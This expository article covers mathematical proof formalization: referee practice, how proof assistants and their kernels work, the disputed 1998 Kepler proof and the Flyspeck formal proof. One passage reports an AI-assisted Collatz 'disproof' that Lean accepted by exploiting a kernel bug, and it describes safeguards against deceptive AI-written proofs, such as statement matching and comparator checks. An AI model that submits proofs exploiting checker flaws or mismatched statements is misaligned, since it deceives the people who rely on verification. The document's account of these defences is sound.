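# Formalization campaigns for proofs that human referees could not settle

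## How mathematicians check a proof and how a computer checks one

Formalizing a mathematical proof means rewriting it in a formal language so that a computer program can check every logical step. Most proofs are never formalized. An expert reads the proof for a journal, and other mathematicians begin to use the result. That works well enough for ordinary papers but badly for a few whose proofs run to thousands of pages, rest on calculations that only a machine can carry out, or contain a step on which experts cannot agree. Since about 2000, mathematicians have picked out some of these proofs and organised a project, called a formalization campaign, to formalize each one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) lists among the finished projects the four colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of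 equal balls, which he proved himself.

### What referees do

A mathematician with a new proof sends it to a journal, and an editor asks a referee, usually a single expert in the area, whether the paper is correct and worth publishing. According to Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, editors customarily ask referees three questions that go back to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood: is it new, is it correct, and is it surprising? Editors add little to these questions beyond a deadline, and authors expect to wait six months or more for an answer.

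Accounts of what referees do in those months were mostly gossip until the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters for *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023). He found that referees typically do not read a proof line by line. They know from experience where its "key places" are, check those in detail, and look harder at anything suspicious. They seldom find a plain mistake and far more often find a gap, a point where they cannot see how one claim follows from the last. The author then tries to fill the gap. Most succeed, but now and then one withdraws the paper. Greiffenhagen also cites an earlier survey of 13 editors, only half of whom expected a referee to check every detail.

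Mathematicians leave routine steps out of published proofs because nobody could take in a proof that included them all, so a referee who wants certainty has to reconstruct them. Two referees spent a whole summer doing this for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing him daily. Few papers get such attention. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), a referee who has met a type of argument before may look only at the details most likely to cause trouble. Editors who demanded a full check would scare their referees away, according to the 2002 essay *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads*. Many mathematicians hold the author responsible for correctness and expect the referee only to be reasonably convinced.

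Mathematicians put up with this because other people also read important results. Greiffenhagen's editors expected the community to eventually find the errors that matter. This can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and nobody spotted the mistake for ten years.

Length alone can keep even determined readers from checking a proof. Frederick Almgren's proof that higher-dimensional soap bubbles are smooth fills 1,728 pages, took more than a decade to write and was published in 2000. In *Formal Proof* (2008), Hales, who might want to cite the theorem, estimated that he would be lucky to work through it in a year. The alternative was to trust the reputations of the author and the editors.

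In a computer-assisted proof, a program carries out calculations too long to do by hand. A referee can read the argument that reduces the theorem to a calculation, but cannot redo the calculation. Under the policy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, referees check the human part in the traditional way, but for the computer part they may examine only the methods used to guard against error. Running the program again is weak evidence of correctness, since a second run repeats any mistake the programmer made. The twelve referees of the Kepler proof faced both a long text and a large body of code.

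More reading helps least when experts disagree about a particular step, because another referee may simply side with one group. Greiffenhagen found that referees and authors disagreed over whether an argument was a proof at all, typically because one side saw a substantial gap where the other saw nothing missing. The dispute over the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers, is of this kind.

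### What a proof assistant does

The idea of a proof with nothing left out is about a century old. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries by the rule that A and "A implies B" together give B. Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that style. Such articles would be far too long. Hales cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 in full in the system of Bourbaki, the French textbook collective, takes more than four trillion symbols.

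A proof assistant is software that makes the idea practical. In *The internals of Lean*, Floris van Doorn (2024) distinguishes it from a computer algebra system, which calculates quickly and is right most of the time, and an automated theorem prover, which takes a statement and searches for a proof. With a proof assistant, the user supplies both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them. The main proof assistants are HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 and mathematicians now use most.

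Formalizing a proof begins with definitions, which need more care than a printed paper gives them. To formalize the theorem that four colours suffice for any map, Georges Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* had to specify that two regions are adjacent only if they touch somewhere other than at a corner. Without that condition, four squares that meet at a single point would all be neighbours, and together with the region around them they would need five colours, so the theorem would be false.

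Users next write the formal statement, which is the theorem in the proof assistant's language, and then the proof. They write the proof in larger steps, much as a mathematician would, and programs called tactics expand each step into elementary ones. If a user needs to prove that two long sums are equal, a tactic produces the chain of arithmetic.

Every elementary step then goes to the kernel, the small part of the software that accepts or rejects each inference. The kernel of HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines of code and ten rules, one of which is that if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*. Only the kernel can create a theorem. A faulty tactic can therefore only waste time, because the kernel rejects the bad steps it produces, and strangers can contribute tactics that nobody has to trust.

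The chain of inferences starts from axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. HOL Light has three. Lean also has three standard ones: that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. A user can add more, and one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean also lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean tracks the axioms behind every theorem, including any use of "sorry", and prints them on request, so a reader can check that a proof relies on nothing beyond the standard three.

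Nobody could do this from scratch each time, so users of a proof assistant build a shared library. Lean's library, Mathlib, held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors by Hales's count in October 2026. Anyone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool of analysis, can cite it from Mathlib. If the library has nothing on a subject, a campaign must first formalize the background, which can be most of the work.

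There is usually an intermediate version between the journal article and the formal text. As Hales described it in 2008, this version is much longer than the article, states every assumption and treats every case. For example, where the article uses a drawing to show that the lines of a network need not cross, the longer text argues the point in words. Campaigns now call this version a blueprint. It splits the proof into small lemmas, so contributors can formalize one lemma each without mastering the whole proof. In autoformalization, an AI system writes the formal text, often directly from the paper.

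### What a successful check establishes

The four colour theorem was an early example of a proof that readers could not check by hand. Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852, while colouring the counties of England, that four colours were enough to keep neighbours distinct, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it for all maps in 1976. Their proof reduced the problem to about a billion cases, which a computer checked. They worked through another 10,000 cases by hand and made several small errors. In 1995 four other mathematicians published a streamlined version with programs for both sets of cases. This removed most doubts, but readers still had to trust that the programs did what the text required. In 2000 Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, proved that part of the 1995 code was correct. As he recalled in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), this only raised the question of whether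 he had described the code's task correctly, and he saw no alternative but to formalize the entire theorem, both text and calculation. He completed the formalization in Coq in 2005.

Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem has some 60,000 lines. He argued that a person needs to read about 230 of them to be sure that it proves the theorem: 30 that define maps and colourings, and 200 that define the real numbers. The computer checks the rest. Every formal proof divides the work in this way. When the kernel accepts the last step, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Editors also want to know whether the result is new and surprising, which people still have to judge. A failed check does not refute a theorem, since the kernel rejects an incomplete proof just as it rejects a wrong one.

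All this assumes that the kernel itself is sound. In 2008 Hales estimated that the leading systems had each had three to five bugs over 15 to 20 years, and he knew of only one proof, in a lesser system, that had to be retracted because of a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug within about an hour of the report, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the proof, and that version had an unrelated bug of its own.

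In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura could cite several, because an AI search had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda had caught them all. Experts found these bugs by looking for them, not through false theorems in circulation, but the bugs show that a second kernel is worth running. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura announced four additional kernels, one of which comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. That proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler that builds the kernel could have bugs. Even so, very little doubt remains about an honest proof that several up-to-date kernels accept.

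The larger risk lies in the formal statement, which no kernel can compare with what its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, gave a two-line illustration on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a Lean definition under the name of the theorem, which in ordinary notation reads:

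for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *n*: if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean compiles this statement even though it is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and with *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 both sides equal 0. Compiling shows only that the statement is well formed. One can also define the claim 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean without proving it.

If a mistake in formalizing a theorem makes the statement false, the error should come to light, because no proof of a false statement should get past the kernel. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker than the theorem, or trivially true, is more dangerous, because the proof goes through and the file looks like a success. *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines by Lean's users, warns that anyone can attach the name of the Riemann hypothesis to a different statement. The guidelines therefore require statement matching, in which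 a Lean expert confirms that the formal statement is the one the author claims to have proved. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers describe a further precaution for proofs that may be deceptive, including unreviewed AI output. Someone must first state the theorem correctly in a separate trusted file, and a program called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

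Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one is easier when the library already contains the definitions it needs. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and an expert can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's two lines at a glance. But in November 2026, when Buzzard was writing, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rested on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain. Whether the formal and informal statements match is the first of four questions he asks about AI-written Lean code. Even when they do match, the formal proof confirms only the theorem. It may take a different route from the written proof, so the argument in the paper can still be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

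## The Kepler conjecture proof of 1998 and its twelve referees

In a 1611 booklet on snowflakes, Johannes Kepler asserted that the tightest way to pack equal balls is the pyramid in which gunners stacked cannonballs and grocers still stack oranges. The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space has a density above π/√18, or about 0.74. Density means the share of a container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows. The pyramid reaches this bound, as do infinitely many other packings built from the same flat layers, because each new layer can settle into either of two sets of hollows. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no packing whose centres form a regular lattice is denser than the pyramid. The conjecture also covers irregular packings, and it stayed open until Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August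 1998.

### Earlier claims

By then experts had reason to distrust announcements of a proof. Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that Buckminster Fuller, the designer of the geodesic dome, had claimed a proof that nobody could take seriously. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, caused far more trouble. He announced a proof in 1990, to wide publicity, and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. In his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), which he edited, Jeffrey Lagarias reports that the reviewers found difficulties and that Hsiang sent the paper elsewhere instead of resubmitting it. The *International Journal of Mathematics* received it in November 1992 and published a 93-page version by the end of 1993, which Lagarias considers rapid for a paper of that length and complexity.

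Hales and three other mathematicians objected in print to Hsiang's claimed proof, and in 1994 Hales published explicit counterexamples to parts of it. Hsiang stood by his paper, but most mathematicians do not accept it. Hales remembers the field as "toxic" for several years. Because of this history he hoped that a journal would publish his own proof quickly, but publication took almost eight years.

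### How the proof works

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the first task is to make the problem finite. In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed cutting space into cells, one around each ball, so that no cell could be more than 74 percent full. That bound would then hold for the whole packing, and each cell's shape depends only on the few dozen balls nearest to it.

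The difficulty is to find the right cells. Giving each ball all the points closer to its centre than to any other centre settles the corresponding question for circles in the plane, but it fails in space. Twelve balls can surround a central one so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, of which the ball fills about 75.5 percent. Cutting space into tetrahedra with their corners at the centres of the balls also fails, since some of these can be about 78.5 percent full. The proof therefore has to count some of the neighbours' empty space towards an overfull cell. Hales and Ferguson combined the two kinds of cell, and their rules for cutting up space and sharing out the volume fill 49 pages. They accepted this complexity because the rules broke the later calculations into pieces small enough for the computers of the 1990s.

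The proof then proceeds by contradiction. If some ball and its neighbours violated the bound, one could record their arrangement as a plane graph, a network drawn without crossings, with a node for each neighbouring ball and a line between two neighbours that lie close together. Hales worked out properties that any such graph must have and called a graph with all of them tame. A computer program then listed every tame graph. The 1998 list has 5,128 entries, each the outline of a possible counterexample.

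Next, Hales and Ferguson had to rule out these graphs. The distances and angles among the balls obey complicated nonlinear constraints. Hales and Ferguson replaced them with looser linear ones, which can be handled by a standard technique, linear programming. If even the looser constraints have no solution, no arrangement of balls matches the graph. When one linear program did not rule out a graph, they split the graph into subcases, and they solved about 100,000 programs in all. Two graphs survive because they belong to the pyramid and its closest relative, which both reach the bound exactly. For these two, Hales and Ferguson showed analytically that small movements of the balls only lower the density.

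The text and the linear programs both rely on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) work through a typical one in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*. It concerns a tetrahedron whose corners are the centres of four balls of radius 1 and whose six edges all measure between 2 and 2.51. A formula with a square root and four arctangents gives the tetrahedron a score. The inequality is that this score is at most its value when all six edges equal 2, which is about 0.055.

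Computers proved these inequalities with interval arithmetic, which stores a range instead of one rounded number and rounds its ends outwards, so the true value always lies inside. If the computed range stays below the constant for a whole box of edge lengths, the inequality holds for every tetrahedron in that box. The ranges tend to be too wide. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is 0. When a range is too wide to settle the inequality, the program halves the box and tries again, sometimes a very large number of times. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales puts the original running time at about 2,000 hours on the workstations of the day.

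### What a reader could and could not check

Hales and Ferguson submitted 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. A determined expert could follow the text with difficulty. It consisted of separate papers, written up like lab reports as the computer finished each part, and the notation and definitions shifted slightly between them. Lagarias notes in *Dense sphere packings* (2015), his review of a later book by Hales, that even the proof that the 49 pages of rules share out space correctly is hard to check.

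The code was much worse. Hales's own programs came to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's to 137,000 lines of C, much of it copied from one file to another. The 1995 program for the four colour theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. According to Hales, Harrison and colleagues, the calculations took thousands of separate runs over four years, and some are hard to find even with the authors' labels. For example, the printed proof cites calculation 821707685, but searching for that number on the website that holds the code finds nothing. The computers were barely fast enough, so the authors had optimized the programs heavily, often without comments explaining how. The programs also switched the processor's rounding mode at least 400 times, and each switch affected every later calculation.

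The graph program could list graphs that were not tame without harming the proof, since these only added false candidates to rule out, but if it missed a tame graph, a possible counterexample would go unexamined and the proof would fail. Yet the published papers only sketch how the program worked, and the referees gave its 2,000 or more lines of Java no more than a "passing glance".

To guard against programming errors, Hales and Ferguson independently wrote code for the inequalities in different languages and compared the results. The comparison would not reveal a case missing from the text, or an inequality that the text stated wrongly and both men programmed as written.

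### Four years of refereeing

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wanted to publish the proof but was uneasy about its reliance on computers. The journal had already accepted a shorter computer-assisted proof in topology, and its practice was to have teams of referees check the code thoroughly. After consulting his colleagues, he invited Hales to submit. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that he hoped a complete check of such a famous result would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs.

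MacPherson appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, the son of László. They began in 1999, after a conference the *Annals* hosted to launch the work, and did most of it in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro 2006) describes their method. Since rerunning the programs would prove little and nobody could inspect three gigabytes of material, the referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the code.

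According to Szpiro, Fejes Tóth reported in July 2002 that the referees were 99 percent certain that the proof was sound. They had found no errors but could not vouch for the whole proof. The blog post *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014) dates the report to 2003. The earlier date fits better, because in January 2003 Hales announced his plan to have a computer check the proof, and Szpiro presents that plan as a response to the outcome of the refereeing.

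MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had not certified the proof and never would, because "they have run out of energy". He added that a clearer manuscript might have led them to a definite answer. He had asked the authors to revise the text, but they had declined to spend another year on it. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2004 he said, "We failed." The referees had looked hard, he said, and "everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said". He repeated the mathematician Ian Stewart's comparison of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

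The editors decided to publish anyway, with a note warning readers that proofs of this type may be impossible to review in full. Hales disliked the idea, and the journal eventually left the note out. An abridged proof appeared in the *Annals* in November 2005, and the full version followed as six papers in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in July 2006.

Instead of attaching a warning to one paper, the *Annals* adopted a general policy that referees need not read code line by line. The policy, still posted on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, limits computer-assisted proofs to exceptionally important theorems and gives examples of good precautions: interval arithmetic against rounding errors, repeated calculation against machine errors, and transparent code with consistency checks against programming errors. Code is transparent enough if an interested person can readily check that it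 essentially does what the authors claim. The 1998 proof did well on rounding and repetition but, judging by how Hales and his colleagues later described their own code, fell short on transparency. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on access, asking that independent researchers be able to examine all the relevant calculations.

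### What the 99 percent could mean

The 99 percent figure survives only in paraphrase. Thomas reports it as Fejes Tóth's own certainty, while Szpiro has him speaking for the whole panel. Both attribute the missing one percent to material that nobody had checked, which Szpiro identifies as the unread lines of code. Neither mentions any step that the referees suspected was wrong.

The foreword to the 2006 publication doesn't put a number on the referees' confidence. In words that Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) attribute to Lagarias in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the review left the referees with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness" of the approach, and convinced them that it reduced the conjecture to optimization problems of a manageable size. This falls short of confirming the proof, because one can believe that a problem is small enough for a computer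 without knowing that the computer solved it correctly. The foreword says people find it hard to check every step reliably because of the large number of inequalities and the complicated proof tree, which is part of the argument itself, not the code.

A referee who is 99 percent certain might mean that the conjecture is true, which most mathematicians already believed before 1998, or that the strategy is right and the authors could repair any mistake. A journal normally requires every step to hold as written, and 99 percent certainty of that is a very demanding standard for a proof of this kind. If the proof consisted only of a thousand inequalities, with independent errors, the chance of an error in each would have to be about one in 100,000. For the 100,000 linear programs, it would have to be about one in ten million. Nobody on the panel had grounds for such estimates, so the number makes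 more sense as a judgement about the strategy and the authors' care than as the probability that no step was wrong.

Simple arithmetic also shows why further reading would have added little. Suppose that at most one of the thousand inequalities is false, and that a referee starts out 90 percent certain that none is. After checking 500 chosen at random without finding a mistake, the referee should be about 95 percent certain. Reaching 99 percent takes about 900 checks, and 99.9 percent takes about 990. Sampling works much better against a fault that spoils many results at once, such as a bug in a routine that every program uses, because almost any sample will reveal it. Within the first year or two, the referees' checks could thus make a general failure very unlikely. The remaining risk lay in isolated errors, which a referee can exclude only by checking nearly everything.

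Referees of an ordinary proof concentrate on its key places. Hales's inequalities had, in the words of the foreword, "little internal structure", so no expert could tell which of them deserved a closer look. People also make mistakes when they check thousands of similar items. A referee who overlooks one error in twenty can reach only limited confidence, even by checking every item once.

MacPherson's complaint about the manuscript therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty. Clearer papers would not have made the calculations readable, but they would have helped with the 250 pages of argument, which contained the one gap that Hales and his colleagues later found while preparing the proof for formalization.

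Most mathematicians accepted the proof without waiting for complete certainty. Poonen (2018) quotes the entry in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's review database, according to which most of the community considered the whole proof and "assumed" it to be correct. Hales wanted more certainty and had concluded that further referees could not provide it.

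## Flyspeck: the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, 2003 to 2014

In January 2003, after the referees had finished but before the proof was published, Hales told the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore that he would have a computer check all of it, both text and code. He later wrote that he started the project out of frustration and wanted to bypass the referees, though he also expected formalization to become central to mathematics. He called the project Flyspeck. The letters F, P and K stand for "Formal Proof of Kepler", and according to the project's home page, the name came from searching an English dictionary for words that contain them in that order.

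### How the project ran

The first result, from Munich, concerned the Java program for listing tame graphs, which the referees had barely examined. Gertrud Bauer, a doctoral student of Tobias Nipkow, rewrote the program in the language of Isabelle, and by 2006 she and Nipkow had proved that the rewritten version cannot miss a tame graph. They then ran it and compared the output with the 1998 list. The list was complete, as Hales and colleagues reported in their 2009 revision of the proof, but nearly half of its 5,128 entries were duplicates or not tame, leaving 2,771.

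That success drew other people in, but most of the work still lay ahead. Early in 2006 Hales estimated that the whole job would take 20 "work-years". *The Changing Nature of Proof*, from the University of Pittsburgh, gives the example of ten people working for two years. Serious work on the text began only in 2008, when the US National Science Foundation funded it. A conference in Hanoi the next year turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration. Hales led the group in Pittsburgh, Nipkow the one in Munich, and Hoang Le Truong the formalizers in Hanoi. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light and worked at Intel, built most of the background library. Alexey Solovyev, whose doctoral thesis grew out of the project, wrote the software that checked the largest calculations.

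Formalization suits a scattered group because the formal statement of a lemma specifies exactly what its author has to prove, and any proof that the kernel accepts will do. The Hanoi group wrote its own tactics, some with Vietnamese names such as *nhanh*, "fast". This freedom also left the project with three slightly different libraries for handling lists, which somebody had to reconcile.

In 2009 Hales and his colleagues thought they were about halfway through. They were using HOL Light for the text, Coq for the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle for the graphs and linear programs. By the end they used HOL Light for everything except the graphs. The Flyspeck project announced the completed proof on 10 August 2014. The journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* received the official account that November and accepted it in December 2016. During the two years of review, the referees reran the proof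 scripts.

### A new proof of the same theorem

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the published argument faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and he counts himself a revisionist. Each week he asked whether the project would gain more from formalizing the existing proof or from improving the mathematics, and until shortly before the end he always chose to improve the mathematics. Gonthier had been able to start from a streamlined second version of the four colour proof, but Flyspeck had only the first version of the Kepler proof, which had never had a full review.

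The original partition of space caused the most trouble. Hales and Ferguson had designed it for the computers of the 1990s, and when Hales wrote out its rules in the detail that formalization needs, the text grew to nearly 600 pages. He feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different partition. He seemed at first to claim a new proof of the Kepler conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he backed away from the claim. Hales adopted the partition anyway. It requires more cases and longer calculations, but it removes most of the complications from the text, which shrank to about 300 pages.

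The proof uses Marchal's cells to turn a question about volumes into one about distances. In a packing of balls of radius 1, each neighbour whose centre is at a distance *d* between 2 and 2.52 from a given ball's centre gets the score (2.52 − *d*)/0.52, which falls linearly from 1 when the two balls touch to 0 at 2.52. The proof's central claim, the local annulus inequality, is that these scores add up to at most 12. In the pyramid the total is exactly 12, because every ball touches twelve others and no other centre lies within 2.52. The blueprint shows that only cases with 15 or fewer neighbours need to be considered. From here the proof follows the 1998 strategy of tame graphs and linear programs.

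Hales also replaced plane graphs with hypermaps, which Gonthier had used for the four colour theorem. Proofs about plane graphs, which are drawings, rely on the reader's visual judgment. A hypermap describes the same network without a picture. Each line has two "darts", one for each end. One permutation of the darts swaps the two ends of a line, another moves around a node, and a third moves around a face. Applying all three in the right order returns every dart to where it started. The proof establishes that the network can be drawn flat without crossings by checking an equation between the numbers of nodes, lines and faces.

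The formal proof has about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, as the 1998 proof did, but they are all new. In 1998 Hales and Ferguson did as much as they could by hand and used the computer only as a last resort. In the new version, the computer proves many of the laborious lemmas. The blueprint for the formal proof is Hales's 2012 book *Dense Sphere Packings*, which he revised as the formalization went on. Every lemma in the book carries a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, so that people could find the matching formal text as either version changed. The book omits the proof of one key inequality, which links the cells to the distances. An unpublished 84-page appendix gives that proof.

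Flyspeck therefore proved the Kepler conjecture without certifying the 1998 proof. Hales and colleagues write in the official account that they cannot declare the original text or code free of errors, because they did not formalize them. The referees had spent years trying to determine whether that proof was correct, but the campaign checked only one part of it, the list of tame graphs, which Bauer and Nipkow confirmed.

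### The formal statement

The formal statement describes a packing by the set *V* of the balls' centres. All balls have radius 1, so *V* counts as a packing if any two different points in it are at least 2 apart. In ordinary notation, the theorem then reads:

for every packing *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, |*V* ∩ *B*(0, *r*)| ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Here *B*(0, *r*) is a spherical container of radius *r* around the origin, and the bars denote the number of centres inside it. The container holds at most π*r*³/√18 centres, plus an error that grows only with its surface area. A ball of radius 1 has 1/*r*³ of the container's volume, so dividing both sides by *r*³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The term *c*/*r* allows for balls that stick out through the container's wall, and it vanishes as *r* grows. The condition *r* ≥ 1 is necessary because even a tiny container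 can hold one centre, while the right-hand side would be close to zero.

The formal statement does not mention density or volume. The usual definition of density would have required measure theory (the general mathematics of volume) and a limit, and readers would have had to check both definitions to know what the theorem meant. Hales reports that the team "took pains to remove all mention of measure". The proof uses volumes throughout, but the kernel checks those steps. A reader of the statement needs to understand only counting, distance, real numbers, square roots and π. The official account includes another formal theorem as evidence that the symbols for these have their normal meanings. For π, the theorem states that π/4 differs from any partial sum of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … by no more than the first omitted term. Hales has since pointed out that a cubical container would have removed π from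 the statement too.

The Lean benchmark problem *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* is to prove the single equation Δ 3 = π/√18. This is shorter than Flyspeck's statement, but a reader has to look up and understand the definition of Δ, a density defined using volumes and an upper limit. The equation also includes the easy half of the result, that some packing reaches the bound, while Flyspeck's statement is only an upper bound. Flyspeck's statement also leaves open which packings reach the bound, and it lets the constant *c* depend on the packing. In fact one *c* works for all packings, and a later calculation, not itself formalized, gives 24,373 as a possible value.

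### Text, graphs and linear programs

The formal proof consists of the text and three calculations. The main theorem, proved in HOL Light, is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the list of tame graphs is complete and the nonlinear inequalities hold. Its proof covers the text and the linear programs. A separate HOL Light proof establishes the inequalities, and an Isabelle proof establishes that the list is complete.

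Most of the early effort in formalizing the text of the proof went into background. Harrison's library had to supply the volumes of balls, cones and tetrahedra and much of the general theory of three-dimensional space. He also wrote a tactic for "without loss of generality", a phrase mathematicians use constantly. On paper, they place a ball at the origin and its neighbour on an axis without comment. HOL Light requires a proof that moving the arrangement changes nothing relevant, and the tactic assembles one from a database of such facts. The "main estimate", the most important property that a counterexample would need to have, was the hardest part of the 1998 text and also the hardest to formalize.

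**The tame graphs.** The new proof changed the definition of tame, so the Munich group had to enumerate the tame graphs again. The program now went through about two billion graphs instead of 20 million and ended with 18,762 tame ones. After some optimization, it still finished in a few hours. The formalization also exposed a bug in the Java program, in a shortcut that exploited symmetry. The 1998 calculation had never run the faulty lines, so its list was right. But in an early draft of the new proof, the bug made the program miss two graphs, and a missed graph could hide a counterexample.

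Isabelle translates the enumeration program into the programming language ML, runs it there, and accepts the result as a theorem, because checking every step in its kernel would take far too much time and memory. Readers therefore have to trust the translation and the ML system as well as the kernel.

Steven Obua, also in Munich, first tackled the linear programs in Isabelle and refuted 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs then on the list. The other 206 had to be split into subcases, which his program did not do. Solovyev later rebuilt this part in HOL Light with automatic splitting, which about half the graphs needed. The final proof contains 43,078 linear programs.

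HOL Light can check these quickly because it does not have to solve them. Take a small example from the official account, with four conditions:

*x* − √2·*y* ≤ π, *x* + *y* ≤ √35, *x* ≥ 5, *y* ≥ 0

The software first replaces the irrational numbers with decimals that loosen the inequalities, which gives *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15 and *x* + *y* ≤ 6. If the looser conditions contradict one another, so do the originals. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding the first cancels the *y* terms and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is below 4.83, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. The multipliers 1 and 1.42 are a certificate. Finding them may take a sophisticated program, but checking them takes only school arithmetic. Flyspeck used an ordinary, unverified solver to find the multipliers, and HOL Light did only the multiplying and adding, so a bug in the solver could produce useless multipliers but not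 a false theorem.

### The nonlinear inequalities

The inequalities, which involve up to six variables, have no such short certificates. Flyspeck proved them as Hales and Ferguson had, by interval arithmetic on smaller and smaller boxes. The number of boxes needed depends mainly on how close the function comes to the limit.

A simple example shows why. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is below 0.26 for every *x* from 0 to 1, since its largest value is 0.25, at *x* = ½. If we treat the whole interval as one box, *x* and 1 − *x* each range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives only an upper bound of 1 for the product. The bound is poor because it pairs the largest *x* with the largest 1 − *x*, which never occur together.

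One can instead cut the interval into equal boxes. In a box that runs from *a* to *b*, the first factor is at most *b* and the second at most 1 − *a*, so the product is at most *b*(1 − *a*). With 50 boxes, the largest of these bounds is exactly 0.26, which is just too large to prove the claim. With 51 boxes, the largest bound comes from the middle box, from 25/51 to 26/51, where both factors are at most 26/51. The product is therefore at most 676/2601, or about 0.2599, which proves the claim.

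Showing that *x*(1 − *x*) is below 0.251 takes 501 equal boxes, and showing that it is below 0.2501 takes 5,001. Each time the gap between the bound and the true maximum shrinks tenfold, the number of boxes grows about tenfold. The growth is far worse in six variables, where cutting each range into just 51 parts makes more than 17 billion boxes.

Hales and Ferguson had met this problem in the 1990s, and Flyspeck kept their remedy, a Taylor approximation. The program evaluates the function at the midpoint of a box and then works out how far the value could move from there, using the slope at the midpoint and a limit on how fast the slope changes. For a box with midpoint *y* and half-width *w*, the toy function is at most *y*(1 − *y*) + |1 − 2*y*|*w* + *w*². The savings are large:

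| Claim about *x*(1 − *x*) | Equal boxes, plain interval arithmetic | Equal boxes, Taylor approximation |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.26 | 51 | 7 |
| below 0.251 | 501 | 17 |
| below 0.2501 | 5,001 | 51 |

A sensible program halves only the boxes that fail, so the boxes end up unequal in size. For the limit 0.26, plain interval arithmetic with halving needs 18 boxes, eight of them in the middle eighth of the interval. For 0.2501, roughly half of the boxes lie in the middle 2 percent. Hales reports that most of the computing time in Flyspeck similarly went on "hot spots", small regions where the function comes very close to zero.

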